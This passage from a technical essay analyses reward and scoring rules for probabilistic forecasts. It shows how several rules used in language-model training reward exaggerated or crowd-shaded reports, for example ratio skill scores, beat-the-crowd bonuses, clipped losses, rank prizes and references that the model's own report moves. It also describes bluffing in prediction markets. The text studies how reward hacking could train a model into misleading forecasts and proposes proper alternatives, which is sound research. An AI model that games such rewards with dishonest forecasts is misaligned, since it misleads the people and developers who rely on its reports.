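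The distortion makes forecasts worse as measured by the ordinary Brier score. Suppose a model agrees with the crowd that an event is 80% likely. If it reports 98.5%, its expected Brier score is 0.194, compared with 0.16 if it reports 80%, but its expected reward is +0.69, compared with zero for the honest report.

Dividing the model's reported odds by the square of the reference's odds recovers its belief only if training has taught the model to exploit the reward fully. A partly trained model's reports will fall somewhere between its belief and the report that maximizes the reward. The correction also fails when reports are capped. With a reference of 99%, every belief above about 9% calls for a report of at least 99.9%. If that is the highest report allowed, a model that believes 10% and a model that believes 90% will give the same answer.

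Subtracting the average reward of a group of rollouts doesn't cure the distortion either, because all rollouts on a question share the same denominator.

### How pooling shrinks it

The collective version adds up the errors over a batch before dividing. Let D be the sum of the reference's squared errors on all the other questions in the batch. The denominator is then D + (1 − b)² if the event happens and D + b² if it doesn't. The same derivation as before gives

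best odds = belief's odds × (D + b²) / (D + (1 − b)²).

With no other questions, D is zero and the multiplier is again the squared odds. As D grows, the two denominators become nearly equal and the multiplier approaches 1.

If every question in a batch has a reference of 80% and the model agrees with it each time, the reference's expected squared error per question is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. With 10 questions, the expected total for the other nine is 1.44. If D is fixed at that value, the multiplier is 2.08/1.48 = 1.41, so the best odds are 5.6 instead of 4 and the best report is about 85%. With 100 questions, D is 15.84, the multiplier is 1.04 and the best report is 80.6%. D actually varies with the other outcomes, and allowing for that raises the best report for 10 questions to about 87% but leaves it at 80.6% for 100. This fits Murphy's finding that the collective score is nearly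 strictly proper from about 100 forecasts.

By this measure, the skill scores reported for language models are safe enough as measurements. On the 500 questions about company filings, an agent's best report differs from its belief by less than a tenth of a percentage point. *ReLiveGym* scores only 35 questions and uses their own base rate as the reference, so each Yes also raises the reference. If the other 34 questions resolve Yes at the expected 20%, an agent that believes 20% does best by reporting about 18%. This matters a little because Jin and colleagues tell each agent the metric at the start, but the effect is small compared with the gaps between models.

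Pooling is less convenient as a reward because a single ratio for a whole batch of rollouts doesn't identify which forecasts were good. A developer could split the ratio into one term per question by dividing each question's squared error by the reference's total squared error over the batch. The tilt for each question would then be as small as in the pooled score, but its size would depend on which other questions were in the batch.

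### Any factor that depends on the outcome

The odds formula is a special case of a rule about weights. Suppose that a reward multiplies a strictly proper score by w₁ if the event happens and by w₀ if it doesn't, with both weights positive. A forecaster with belief q expects

q w₁ S(p, 1) + (1 − q) w₀ S(p, 0).

Dividing this by q w₁ + (1 − q) w₀, which doesn't contain p, turns it into the expected score of a forecaster whose belief is

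q′ = q w₁ / [q w₁ + (1 − q) w₀].

Because S is strictly proper, the best report is q′, whose odds are the odds of q times w₁/w₀. Multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome therefore changes the best report unless the two weights are equal, whereas subtracting an amount that depends on the outcome leaves it unchanged, as the proof for score differences showed.

A skill score built on the log score has the same defect. Suppose the reward is 1 − ln P / ln P_ref, where P and P_ref are the probabilities that the model and the reference gave to the actual outcome. If the reference forecast is 80%, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting odds about 7.2 times the odds it estimates. A model whose estimate is 80% should then report about 97%.

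Developers could introduce such weights without thinking of them as part of the score. Most answers are No in many sets of news questions, so a developer might triple the reward on questions that resolved Yes to balance the data. A model that believes 27% would then do best by reporting 53%. A developer might also multiply the score by the crowd's squared error to make the model concentrate on questions the crowd got wrong. This reverses the weights in the skill score. If the crowd and the model both believe 80%, the model's best report is 20%.

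Leaving a question out of the score is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *ReLiveGym* scores only questions that resolved within the 31 days. If some of the other 25 questions could have closed early only with a Yes, like the Moon landing question on Metaculus, the agents would have been scored on them only if the event happened, so the best forecast would be 100%. Choosing the questions by something known in advance, such as their scheduled closing date, avoids this problem.

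### Dividing by a quantity fixed in advance

The simplest repair replaces the reference's actual error with the error it would expect if it were right, b(1 − b):

reward = [(b − y)² − (p − y)²] / [b(1 − b)].

The top is the Brier score difference, and the bottom doesn't depend on the outcome or on the report. The expected reward is therefore

[(q − b)² − (q − p)²] / [b(1 − b)],

which is highest at p = q and lower everywhere else. This makes the reward strictly proper, provided that the model's report cannot influence b. Copying the reference still earns exactly zero, and if the reference is calibrated, perfect foresight earns 1 on average, just as it would under the skill score.

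A perfect forecast doesn't earn 1 every time, however. With a reference of 80%, a forecast of 100% earns 0.25 if the event happens, and a forecast of 0% earns 4 if it doesn't. The developer gives up a fixed maximum reward to get honest reports.

The same idea works for a pooled score. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the Brier skill score stays proper if its denominator is μ(1 − μ), where μ is a base rate from data other than the questions being scored. For the company filings, the training rate of 32.9% gives a denominator of 0.2208 instead of 0.2238. The trained model's skill would fall from 11.6% to 10.4% and GPT-5's from 11.3% to 10.0%, so their order would not change. The constant forecast would score −1.4% instead of zero. Murphy had also identified strictly proper standardised versions of the Brier score in 1973.

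Dividing by b(1 − b) changes which questions dominate training. If the model is right to differ from the reference by ten points, the expected reward is 0.04 when the reference is 50% and about 1 when the reference is 1%. A developer may want this, since going from 1% to 11% is a bigger discovery than going from 50% to 60%. But a few long shots could dominate a batch. A floor on the denominator, such as 0.05, limits this and keeps the score proper because the floor, like the reference, is fixed in advance.

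### Winkler's asymmetric score

In *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994), Winkler notes that the standard scores are symmetric, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has the worst expected score when the probability is one half, even if that probability is unusual for that kind of event. Winkler developed a family of asymmetric proper scores that measure skill better and are easier to compare across situations, and applied a quadratic one to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

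The quadratic score also starts with the Brier score difference, but its divisor depends on which side of the reference the report falls:

reward = [(b − y)² − (p − y)²] / (1 − b)² if p ≥ b,

reward = [(b − y)² − (p − y)²] / b² if p < b.

The reference forecast always scores zero. A forecast of 100% scores 1 if the event happens, and a forecast of 0% scores 1 if it doesn't, so the maximum is still 1, as in the skill score.

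The previous proof doesn't apply because the divisor depends on p, but an argument by cases shows that the score is strictly proper. Suppose the model's belief q is above b. Among reports of b or higher, the divisor is the constant (1 − b)², so the best report is p = q, with a positive expected reward of (q − b)²/(1 − b)². Any report below b is further from q than b is, so its expected score difference is negative, and dividing by a positive number keeps it negative. Reporting q therefore beats every alternative. If q is below b, the same argument works with the sides exchanged. If q equals b, every report other than b has a negative expected reward.

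With a reference forecast of 80%, a model that believes and reports 90% gets +0.75 if the event happens and −4.25 if it doesn't, an expected reward of +0.25 under its own belief. For a model that believes and reports 50%, the expected reward is +0.14. The ratio reward would have led that model to report 94% instead.

Gneiting and Raftery give a more general way to build such scores. They show that every regular strictly proper score for a yes/no question comes from a strictly convex function G, a curve that bends upwards everywhere, through

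S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p),

where G′ is the slope of G. The value G(q) is what an honest forecaster with belief q expects to earn. To make a score relative to a reference, one can choose a curve whose lowest point is zero at b and which rises to 1 at both 0% and 100%. Winkler's quadratic score uses ((q − b)/(1 − b))² above b and ((b − q)/b)² below it. Other curves of this shape would also work, so a developer who dislikes the size of the penalties can choose a different one.

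With a reference of 95%, a model that reports 99% gets a Winkler score of +0.96 if the event happens and −31 if it doesn't. Dividing by b(1 − b) instead gives +0.05 and −1.6. Both rewards are strictly proper and average zero if the true probability is 97%, but Winkler's makes every gain and loss 19 times larger for forecasts above 95%. One upset on such a question could outweigh dozens of ordinary questions in a training batch.

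*Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* (Jose, Nau and Winkler, 2009) constructs larger families of strictly proper scores for questions with more than two answers. These scores measure a forecast's value relative to any chosen reference distribution, and some also account for the order of the answers. On a question about next month's inflation with half-point brackets, a forecaster who put most of the probability on the bracket next to the correct one would do better under an order-sensitive score than one who put it three brackets away. Both would get the same log score if they gave the correct bracket the same probability.

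## Rewards for beating the crowd, for profit and for rank

A score difference rewards honesty because the forecaster receives the full difference, whether positive or negative. Developers and contest organisers often add another step, such as counting how often a forecaster beats the reference, ignoring its losses, betting on its forecasts or giving a prize to whoever comes first. Most of these steps change which reported forecast earns the most, even though they seem to serve the same goal.

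### One point for beating the crowd

Suppose the reward is 1 if the model's forecast is closer to the outcome than the crowd's, and 0 otherwise. The crowd says 60% and the model believes 55%. Any report above 60% is closer if the event happens, and any report below 60% is closer if it doesn't. The model therefore expects to win 45% of the time if it honestly reports 55%, and 55% of the time if it reports 61%. This reward encourages the model to report a higher probability than the crowd's even though it believes the probability is lower.

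If the model believes an event has probability q, it expects a report above the crowd's forecast to win with probability q and a report below it to win with probability 1 − q. The better side depends only on whether q is above 50%, so the model gains by misreporting whenever q lies between 50% and the crowd's forecast. If the crowd's forecast is 90% and the model believes 80%, an honest report wins 20% of the time and a report of 91% wins 80%. Even when the model's belief is already on the better side, it has no incentive to report that belief accurately. With the crowd at 60% and a belief of 70%, reports of 61%, 70% and 100% all win 70% of the time.

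If the code awards the point for being at least as close as the crowd ("≥"), a model can earn it every time by copying the crowd, and no other report can do better. Requiring the model to be strictly closer (">") rewards exaggeration instead.

A proper score with an added bonus for beating the crowd still encourages dishonest reports unless the bonus is tiny. Suppose the reward is the Brier difference plus such a bonus, and again the crowd is at 60% and the forecaster believes 55%. Moving the report from 55% to just above 60% worsens the expected Brier difference by 0.0025 and raises the chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so any bonus above 0.025 makes the move worthwhile. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies forecasters who care about both their score and doing better than a rival. It finds that they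 should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. This makes a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident, although a reader who knows about the incentive can correct for it.

### Ignoring the losses

A developer might instead use the Brier difference as the reward when it is positive and set the reward to zero when it is negative, perhaps to stop a few terrible forecasts from dominating a batch.

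Suppose the crowd says 60% and the model agrees. If the model honestly reports 60%, it earns nothing. A report of 100% earns 0.16 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. A report of 0% earns 0.36 if the event doesn't happen and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144. The model therefore does best by reporting 0%, even though it thinks the event is more likely than not.

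An extreme report loses nothing if it is wrong, and it earns a larger reward if it is right and goes against the crowd. If the crowd's forecast is b and the model's own belief is q, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0% when q is below b²/(b² + (1 − b)²) and 100% when q is above it. With the crowd at 60%, the threshold is 69%. With the crowd at 80%, it is 94%, so a model that believes 90% still does best by reporting 0%, even though it thinks the event is more likely than the crowd does.

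Capping losses instead of removing them helps only if the cap is high enough. In the 60% example, the extreme reports beat an honest one as long as the largest possible loss is smaller than 0.24. For a model that agrees with the crowd, the general threshold is b(1 − b).

### Betting on the forecast

Prediction markets offer another natural reward, the money that a forecast would have made. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests language models on live questions from Kalshi. One of its measures, Average Return, puts $1 on every market. It buys Yes contracts if

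p / (price of Yes) ≥ (1 − p) / (price of No),

and No contracts otherwise. The return is the number of contracts bought if the bet wins and zero if it loses, so a return of 1 means breaking even.

If the two prices add up to a dollar, the rule buys Yes whenever the report is at or above the Yes price. Suppose the Yes price is 60 cents and the forecaster's belief is 80%. For any report from 60% to 100%, the rule buys Yes, with an expected return of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. For any lower report, it buys No, with an expected return of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. An honest report always leads to the better bet, so the rule is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because reports of 61% and 100% earn as much as the honest 80%.

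Like the point for beating the crowd, Average Return depends only on which side of the reference the report falls on. But a winning bet pays one divided by its price, so unlikely outcomes pay more. This moves the probability above which a forecaster should bet on yes from 50% to the market price, which is the correct threshold.

A forecaster betting against a market price can be far less accurate than another and still earn more. Suppose the price is 60% and the true probability is 65%. A forecaster who says 55% is ten points off, buys No and gets back 88 cents per dollar on average. One who says 95% is thirty points off, with nine times the excess Brier loss, but buys Yes and gets back $1.08.

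On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport, GPT-5 had the best return of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, at 0.943, a loss of almost six cents per dollar. The market baseline, which repeats the market's probability, returned 0.899. The gap is within the margin of error, and the two Brier scores were also close, at 0.184 and 0.187. The baseline's return is hard to interpret because repeating the market price produces a tie in the formula, and on a tie the rule buys Yes. If the benchmark applied this rule literally, 0.899 is the return from buying Yes on everything.

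As a training reward, Average Return would be noisy as well as uninformative. At a fair price of 2 cents, a $1 bet on Yes has a 1-in-50 chance of paying $50, and the standard deviation of its return is $7. At 50 cents the standard deviation is only $1, so a few long shots could largely determine the average return of a whole batch.

A developer might try to fix the indifference by betting more when the model disagrees more, for example by buying p − b contracts. The profit is then (p − b)(y − b), and its expected value is (p − b)(q − b). This is a straight line in p, so a model with a belief above the price should report 100%. With a price of 60% and a belief of 70%, the honest report expects a profit of 1 cent and a report of 100% expects 4 cents. What is missing is a charge for the size of the bet, as a little algebra on the Brier difference shows:

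(b − y)² − (p − y)² = 2(p − b)(y − b) − (p − b)².

The first term on the right is the profit on 2(p − b) contracts, and the second is a fee that grows with the square of the disagreement. The fee makes exaggeration unprofitable. The Kelly bet described earlier also does this, by measuring the growth of the bettor's money instead of the profit.

### Prizes for rank

Most forecasting contests reward rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The one-point reward for beating the crowd creates the same incentive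 to exaggerate.

In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, to predict American college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The same incentive would appear if a developer rewarded only the best of several rollouts on a question. If eight rollouts give forecasts ranging from 55% to 85%, the 85% forecast scores best when the event happens and the 55% forecast scores best when it doesn't, so a 70% forecast never gets the reward, even if 70% is the correct probability.

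Forecasters competing for rank have less incentive to distort their forecasts when there are more questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knows the true distributions and competes with 30 others on five numerical questions. Honest reports put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In a separate test, the benefit of distorting a single forecast fell sharply after about ten questions.

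Contests with few questions per player can also put reckless forecasters on top, even if nobody plans it. *Cleaning the Glass*, a basketball site, ran a contest that scored players by the difference between their Brier score and that of the crowd's median. Its leaderboard listed anyone with at least five completed questions. The site's *Predict Scoring FAQ* reports that users who had answered 100% or 0% filled the top of the early leaderboard. Someone who answers 100% to five unrelated questions, each with a true probability of 70%, has a 17% chance of getting all five right, so if enough players do this, several will have perfect records.

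Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some reports must do equally well. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the squared error, each forecaster wins with probability

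1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities always add up to one. The term in brackets is a score difference, so a forecaster maximises her chance of winning by maximising a proper score. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) introduced the idea in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, where they paid each forecaster the difference directly. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

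But a prize that goes to the better forecaster 50.5% of the time is close to a coin toss. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. With more independent questions, the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100%, and forecasters still do best by reporting honestly as long as they treat the questions as unrelated. But if the first forecaster correctly gave a probability of 80% on every question, she would need about 27,000 questions to win with 95% probability, compared with about 170 if the prize went by total Brier score. A developer training a model can avoid this problem by rewarding every rollout in proportion to its score difference instead of awarding a single prize.

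### Is Metaculus's prize rule "essentially proper"?

Metaculus adds up each forecaster's Peer scores over a tournament, counting zero for questions they skip. The total determines their rank. Forecasters with a positive total get a share of the prize money proportional to its square, and those with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus says that with enough independent questions this method is "essentially proper".

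Metaculus squares Peer totals because prizes proportional to the unsquared totals would spread the money too thinly, as Sylvain explains in the Metaculus post *New Tournament Scoring*. When Metaculus applied the candidate prize rules to past tournaments, squared Peer totals gave the best forecaster 21% of the money on average and the top ten 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the previous rule.

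That rule took the exponential of the summed Relative scores, which created a worse incentive. As with the Kelly bettor's wealth, each question multiplies a forecaster's claim on the prize money by the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the crowd's. If the crowd says 60% and the forecaster believes 70%, the expected multiplier is 1.04 for an honest report and 1.17 for a report of 99.9%, the highest that Metaculus allows. Adding questions doesn't remove this incentive to exaggerate for a forecaster with a small share of the money. Another drawback, Sylvain notes, is that over many questions the exponential gives all the money to one person.

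Squaring also favours risk, but less as the total grows. Suppose one question remains in a tournament with many competitors, everyone else says 60%, and the forecaster believes 80%. The table shows which reported probability has the highest expected prize, given the forecaster's total from earlier questions.

| Total so far | Best report | Expected prize compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.1% | honesty earns nothing |
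| 0 | 99.9% | about 3 times as much |
| 300 | 99.9% | 1.5% more |
| 600 | 83% | 0.1% more |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.02% more |

Metaculus's claim holds up well for a forecaster with 600 points, the total from averaging +20 on 30 questions. Their best report is three percentage points above what they believe, and the gain from it is negligible. At a total of −40, the rule is a clipped reward. An honest report can't lift the total above zero, so the forecaster does best by betting against an event they think is 80% likely, because an upset would bring the largest reward.

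The claim also depends on the questions being independent. Five questions that all depend on the same election behave like one question with five times the points. A total of 600 then counts as only 120 on the table's scale, and the best report is again 99.9%. Metaculus typically gives less weight to questions it finds highly correlated.

Adding questions also doesn't help a forecaster who is worse than the field. Suppose someone loses 20 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of 60. The more questions there are, the less likely they are to finish above zero. On a normal approximation, their average total when they do finish above zero never exceeds about 180 points, however long the tournament. They still have an incentive to exaggerate, because they earn nothing unless they finish above zero. A human may not care about a tiny chance of a prize. But a language model early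 in training might well be in this position, and training would push it towards whatever earned a reward.

Exaggerated forecasts can sometimes be useful to the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, in one standard model of shared and private information, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest forecasts.

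### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), an early attempt to train a language model on forecasting, Halawi and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write up to 16 forecasts with reasoning for each question and date. They kept the forecasts with a better Brier score than the crowd's and fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate them. This selection works like the one-point reward because it keeps forecasts that beat the crowd and discards those that don't.

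The researchers saw that this could make the model overconfident, so they discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to produce the training target. Of 73,632 outputs, 13,253 remained, and they trained on the 6,000 most recent.

Suppose the original forecasts are spread evenly around the crowd's forecast b. If the event happens, the survivors lie between b and b + 0.15 and average b + 0.075. If it doesn't, they average b − 0.075. Over many questions where the event happens with probability q, the average surviving forecast is

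b + 0.075(2q − 1).

Averaging with the crowd halves the shift, to 0.0375(2q − 1). The target therefore stays, on average, within four points of the crowd.

The shift's direction depends on whether q is above 50%, but it should depend on whether q is above b. If the crowd forecasts 80% for events that happen 60% of the time, the surviving forecasts average 81.5%, slightly further from the truth than the crowd's. The 15-point window limits the damage but doesn't correct the direction. Real outputs would do better than evenly spread ones if the models had information the crowd lacked, because more of their forecasts would fall on the correct side and survive.

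The fine-tuned model's input was the question and summaries of news articles, without the crowd's forecast. The full system combined its forecasts with those of an ordinary GPT-4 and had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. The system scored 0.186 with only the ordinary GPT-4, so fine-tuning helped a little.

Later training mostly dropped the filter. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning by Turtel and others that used the outcome directly, for example with the negative Brier score as the reward, and improved Brier scores by 5–10%. The 2026 training runs described earlier, on GPT-OSS-120B and in *FutureWorld*, also reward the forecast's own score. These rewards penalise bad forecasts instead of dropping them from the data, so exaggeration lowers the model's average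 reward. Lee and colleagues warn that enough training on outcomes can still drive forecasts towards 0% or 100%. This can happen even with a proper score if the model memorises how its training questions turned out, because it is then nearly certain of the answers.

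## When the reference forecast depends on the model's own report

The proof that a score difference rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster's report can't change the baseline score being subtracted. This is nearly true for one person forecasting alongside thousands of others. The assumption is less safe for an AI model whose forecasts other people copy, whose trades move the market price, or whose copies make up a large part of the crowd.

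### The independence condition

When the forecaster reports p, let R₁(p) be the amount subtracted if the event happens and R₀(p) the amount subtracted if it doesn't. The independence condition is that, on any given question, neither R₁(p) nor R₀(p) depends on p. Indirect effects also violate the condition, for example when the reference is the average of other people's forecasts and a higher report would lead them to raise those forecasts.

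The subtracted amount may still depend on the outcome, which is harmless when the reward is a difference but not when it is a ratio, as with the skill score.

The reference may also depend on information that the model sees. The crowd may have read the same articles, or the model may have seen the crowd's forecast. The articles or the forecast can change the model's belief q, but both are fixed by the time the model chooses its report, so reporting q is still best.

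Dependence on the report itself is what does the damage, though not in every form. Suppose a platform with n forecasters computed a Peer score by subtracting the average log score of everyone, including the forecaster. The result would be

ln P − average over all n = (1 − 1/n) × (ln P − average over the others).

This is the ordinary Peer score times a positive constant, so including your own score in an average of scores doesn't change the best report. The best report can change if you instead include your own forecast in an average of forecasts and then score that average.

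### When the average includes the model's forecast

Suppose the reference is an average in which the model's report has weight w, and the others' mean forecast is c:

b = (1 − w)c + wp.

The expected Brier difference is (q − b)² − (q − p)², as before, but b now moves with p. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q − p = w(q − b). Substituting for b and solving gives

best report = (q + wc) / (1 + w).

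This is a weighted average of the model's belief and the others' forecast. With q = 0.8, c = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the best report is 0.85/1.1, or about 77.3%. Moving the report from 77.3% to 80% would make the model slightly more accurate, but it would also make the reference more accurate, which would lower the reward by more than the model's own improvement raised it. The reward therefore trains the model to move its reports away from its belief and towards the crowd's forecast.

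The table shows how this grows with the model's weight, for the same belief of 80% and the same crowd at 50%.

| Model's weight in the reference | Best report | Expected reward if honest | Expected reward at best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 1% | 79.7% | 0.0882 | 0.0882 |
| 10% | 77.3% | 0.0729 | 0.0736 |
| 30% | 73.1% | 0.0441 | 0.0485 |
| 50% | 70.0% | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |

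At a weight of 10%, the model gains less than 0.001 per question by shading its report, which noise in the outcomes could easily hide during training. The gain grows roughly with the square of the weight, so it matters much more at 30%. The log score has a milder form of the same flaw, with a best report of about 78.1% at a weight of 10%.

Leaving the model's own report out of the average sets its weight w to zero, which makes honest reporting the best strategy again. A developer who has only the full average b can calculate the mean of the other forecasts as c = (b − wp)/(1 − w), where p is the model's report. If w is 0.1, the model honestly reports 80%, and the full average is 53%, the others' mean is (0.53 − 0.08)/0.9 = 50%.

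When the reference is a median that includes the forecaster's own number, as in the 2022 example from Metaculus, the incentive to misreport depends on whether the total number of forecasts is odd or even. An odd total doesn't reward dishonesty. With others at 40% and 60%, any report between them becomes the median and earns zero, and a forecaster who believes 70% still does best by reporting 70%. With an even total, the median is the average of the two middle forecasts, so the report of a forecaster near the middle has a weight of one half in the median. With others at 40%, 50% and 70%, someone who believes 62% does best under the Brier difference by reporting 58%.

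### Followers

Leaving out the model's own entry doesn't help if other people copy it. If a popular AI publishes 80% and 30 of the other 100 forecasters copy whatever it publishes, its report has a weight of 30% in their average, and the best report is 73.1%. The weight is also 30%, and the same formula applies, if everyone moves 30% of the way from their own forecast to the AI's.

A developer can avoid this by taking the reference from forecasts that people made before the AI published its own.

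A human who shares evidence has a similar problem. Sempere and Lawsen point out that anyone rewarded for relative accuracy loses by explaining their reasoning, because rivals can use it. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus at the time had commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered, and one top-ten forecaster said they commented less after realising they were better off not sharing. We can't tell from these figures how much the same people would comment without the incentive.

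Their proposed remedy is a collaborative score, which rewards a forecaster for both their own accuracy and the aggregate's, measured against a prior forecast that the organiser fixes in advance. They leave the proof that this score is proper to the reader, but it is not proper in the ordinary sense if the aggregate includes the forecaster's own report. Suppose the two Brier scores count equally, the forecaster's report has a weight of 10% in the aggregate, the others say 50% and the forecaster believes 80%. The forecaster then maximises their expected score by reporting 82.7%, because exaggerating pulls the aggregate closer to 80%. An aggregate that excludes the forecaster's report, but includes the reports of people who read the forecaster's comments, would still reward sharing information without rewarding exaggeration.

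### Trades that move the price

An AI that trades on its forecast can move the market price that later serves as its reference. If the price starts at c and the trades move it a fraction w of the way to the AI's report p, the reference is again (1 − w)c + wp. With a starting price of 50%, a belief of 80% and trades that move the price 40% of the way, the report with the highest expected score is 71.4%. An AI with enough money to move the price all the way to its report would always score zero, however much its trades had improved the market's accuracy.

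The incentive is worse if the model can choose its trades separately from its reported forecast. It could sell until the price falls from 50% to 30% and then report 80%. This would raise its expected Brier difference from 0.09 to 0.25, and nothing would offset that gain if the reward doesn't include trading losses. Recording the price before the model's first order removes both incentives on that question.

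People can also worsen the reference without trading. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who uses puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she answers. Suppose she and nine others all correctly forecast 80%, so her expected relative Brier score is zero. One puppet forecasting 0% would raise her expected score to about 0.064 per question. The puppet also raises the nine others' scores, so she benefits most on questions that few of her rivals answer.

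The same paper describes a more elaborate case. In 2017, an obscure firm called Delphi Analytica released a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a contract on her re-election on PredictIt, a prediction market, fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. The firm denied trying to move the market, and the political scientist who investigated thought trolling was the likelier motive. Even so, that day's lowest price would have been an easier baseline for anyone rewarded for beating it.

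Over a longer period, prices can also come to reflect information from AI models' forecasts. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market in which traders' orders change prices, the prices enter the public record, and traders retrain their forecasting algorithms on that record. In a simulated market of neural networks, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model fell by 44% as more traders adopted it, because prices already contained much of its analysis. Under a market-relative reward, a trader too small to move the price would still do best by reporting honestly, but its rewards would shrink as other traders improved, even if its own forecasts stayed as good.

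### Many copies in one crowd

Suppose a crowd of 100 contains 40 copies of one model, and the other 60 forecasters average 50%. If we leave out only one copy's own report, the remaining 99 forecasts still include 39 from other copies.

Whether this distorts the forecasts depends on how the model learns. If each training update treats the other copies' forecasts as fixed, the independence condition holds and each copy scores best by reporting what it believes. The same applies when the model's own rollouts serve as its peers. But if a developer compares whole versions of the model by their average relative score, changing the version changes all 40 reports at once. The weight is then 39/99, and a version that believes 80% scores best by reporting 71.5%. Leaving every copy out of the reference forecast, instead of just the one being scored, removes this distortion.

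Copies also make a weak crowd. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, trade on which of two answers to a factual question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. The standard formula for how many independent forecasters N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

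where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies could be worth more than 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The researchers found accuracy roughly flat from 5 copies to 40, and about the same as for a single copy. Across four model families, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

These were trivia questions designed around common misconceptions, which may make errors more alike than they would be on questions about future events. But if models do share errors when forecasting, a relative reward can't correct them. If the model and all the copies say 80% when the true probability is 60%, the difference between their scores is zero, even though the error adds 0.04 to each one's expected Brier score.

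### Bluffing in a market that pays score differences

Hanson's market scoring rule, described earlier, subtracts the previous forecast's score from the trader's own. This rewards honesty for a single trade because, as *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) notes, the trader can't control the subtracted score. A trader who comes back later faces a price that others set after seeing the earlier trade, so their first report has affected the reference for the second.

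For example, suppose a bill has a 90% chance of passing if two undecided senators both support it and a 10% chance otherwise. Each senator is equally likely to support or oppose it, independently of the other. Alice knows how one will vote and Bob knows how the other will. The market opens at 30%, and payments in dollars are 100 times the difference in natural log scores.

Alice knows that her senator opposes the bill, so she thinks it has a 10% chance of passing. If she honestly moves the price there, she expects to earn about $12, and Bob, who infers what she knows, leaves it alone. If she instead moves the price to 50%, as she would if her senator supported the bill, she expects to lose about $25 on that trade, but Bob believes her. Half the time, Bob's own senator supports the bill, so he moves the price to 90%, and Alice expects to earn about $176 by moving it back to 10%. The other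 half of the time, Bob moves it to 10% himself and leaves her nothing to correct. Her second trade therefore earns $88 on average, and she expects a total of about $63.

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) describes bluffing, in which a trader bets against their own information to mislead later traders and then profits from their mistakes. The paper shows that whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' information is related.

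In one example of a market where traders still bet honestly, they bet on whether a factory used good or bad materials. Each trader owns one product, which has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are bad. Once you know the quality of the materials, knowing whether one trader's product broke doesn't help you predict whether another's did. Under this condition, called conditional independence, honest betting is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no trader gains by deviating.

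The result reverses when the pieces of information are independent and jointly determine the outcome, like votes in an election or those of the two senators above. If everyone expects honest trades, somebody gains by bluffing, so honesty is not an equilibrium. If trading can continue forever, there is no equilibrium in which the traders reveal everything they know in a finite number of trades. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) attributes the difference to complementarity. The senators' votes are worth more together than apart, which gives a trader a reason to trade again after the other has traded. Evidence about the factory's materials overlaps, so a trader who waits lets others use it first.

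Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payments for later trades. In the senators example, Alice would stop gaining from the bluff if her second trade paid less than about 42% of its full amount. In the market with endless trading, they prove that this discounting makes the price converge to the price that all the traders' information would support.

A language model that gives one forecast per question can't profit from a second trade. An agent that updates its forecasts for weeks, while other agents see and respond to them, is in Alice's position if its reward adds up the score differences over time. Training could lead it to make misleading forecasts without giving it any intention to deceive, by reinforcing sequences of forecasts that received more total reward.

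### Choosing which questions to answer

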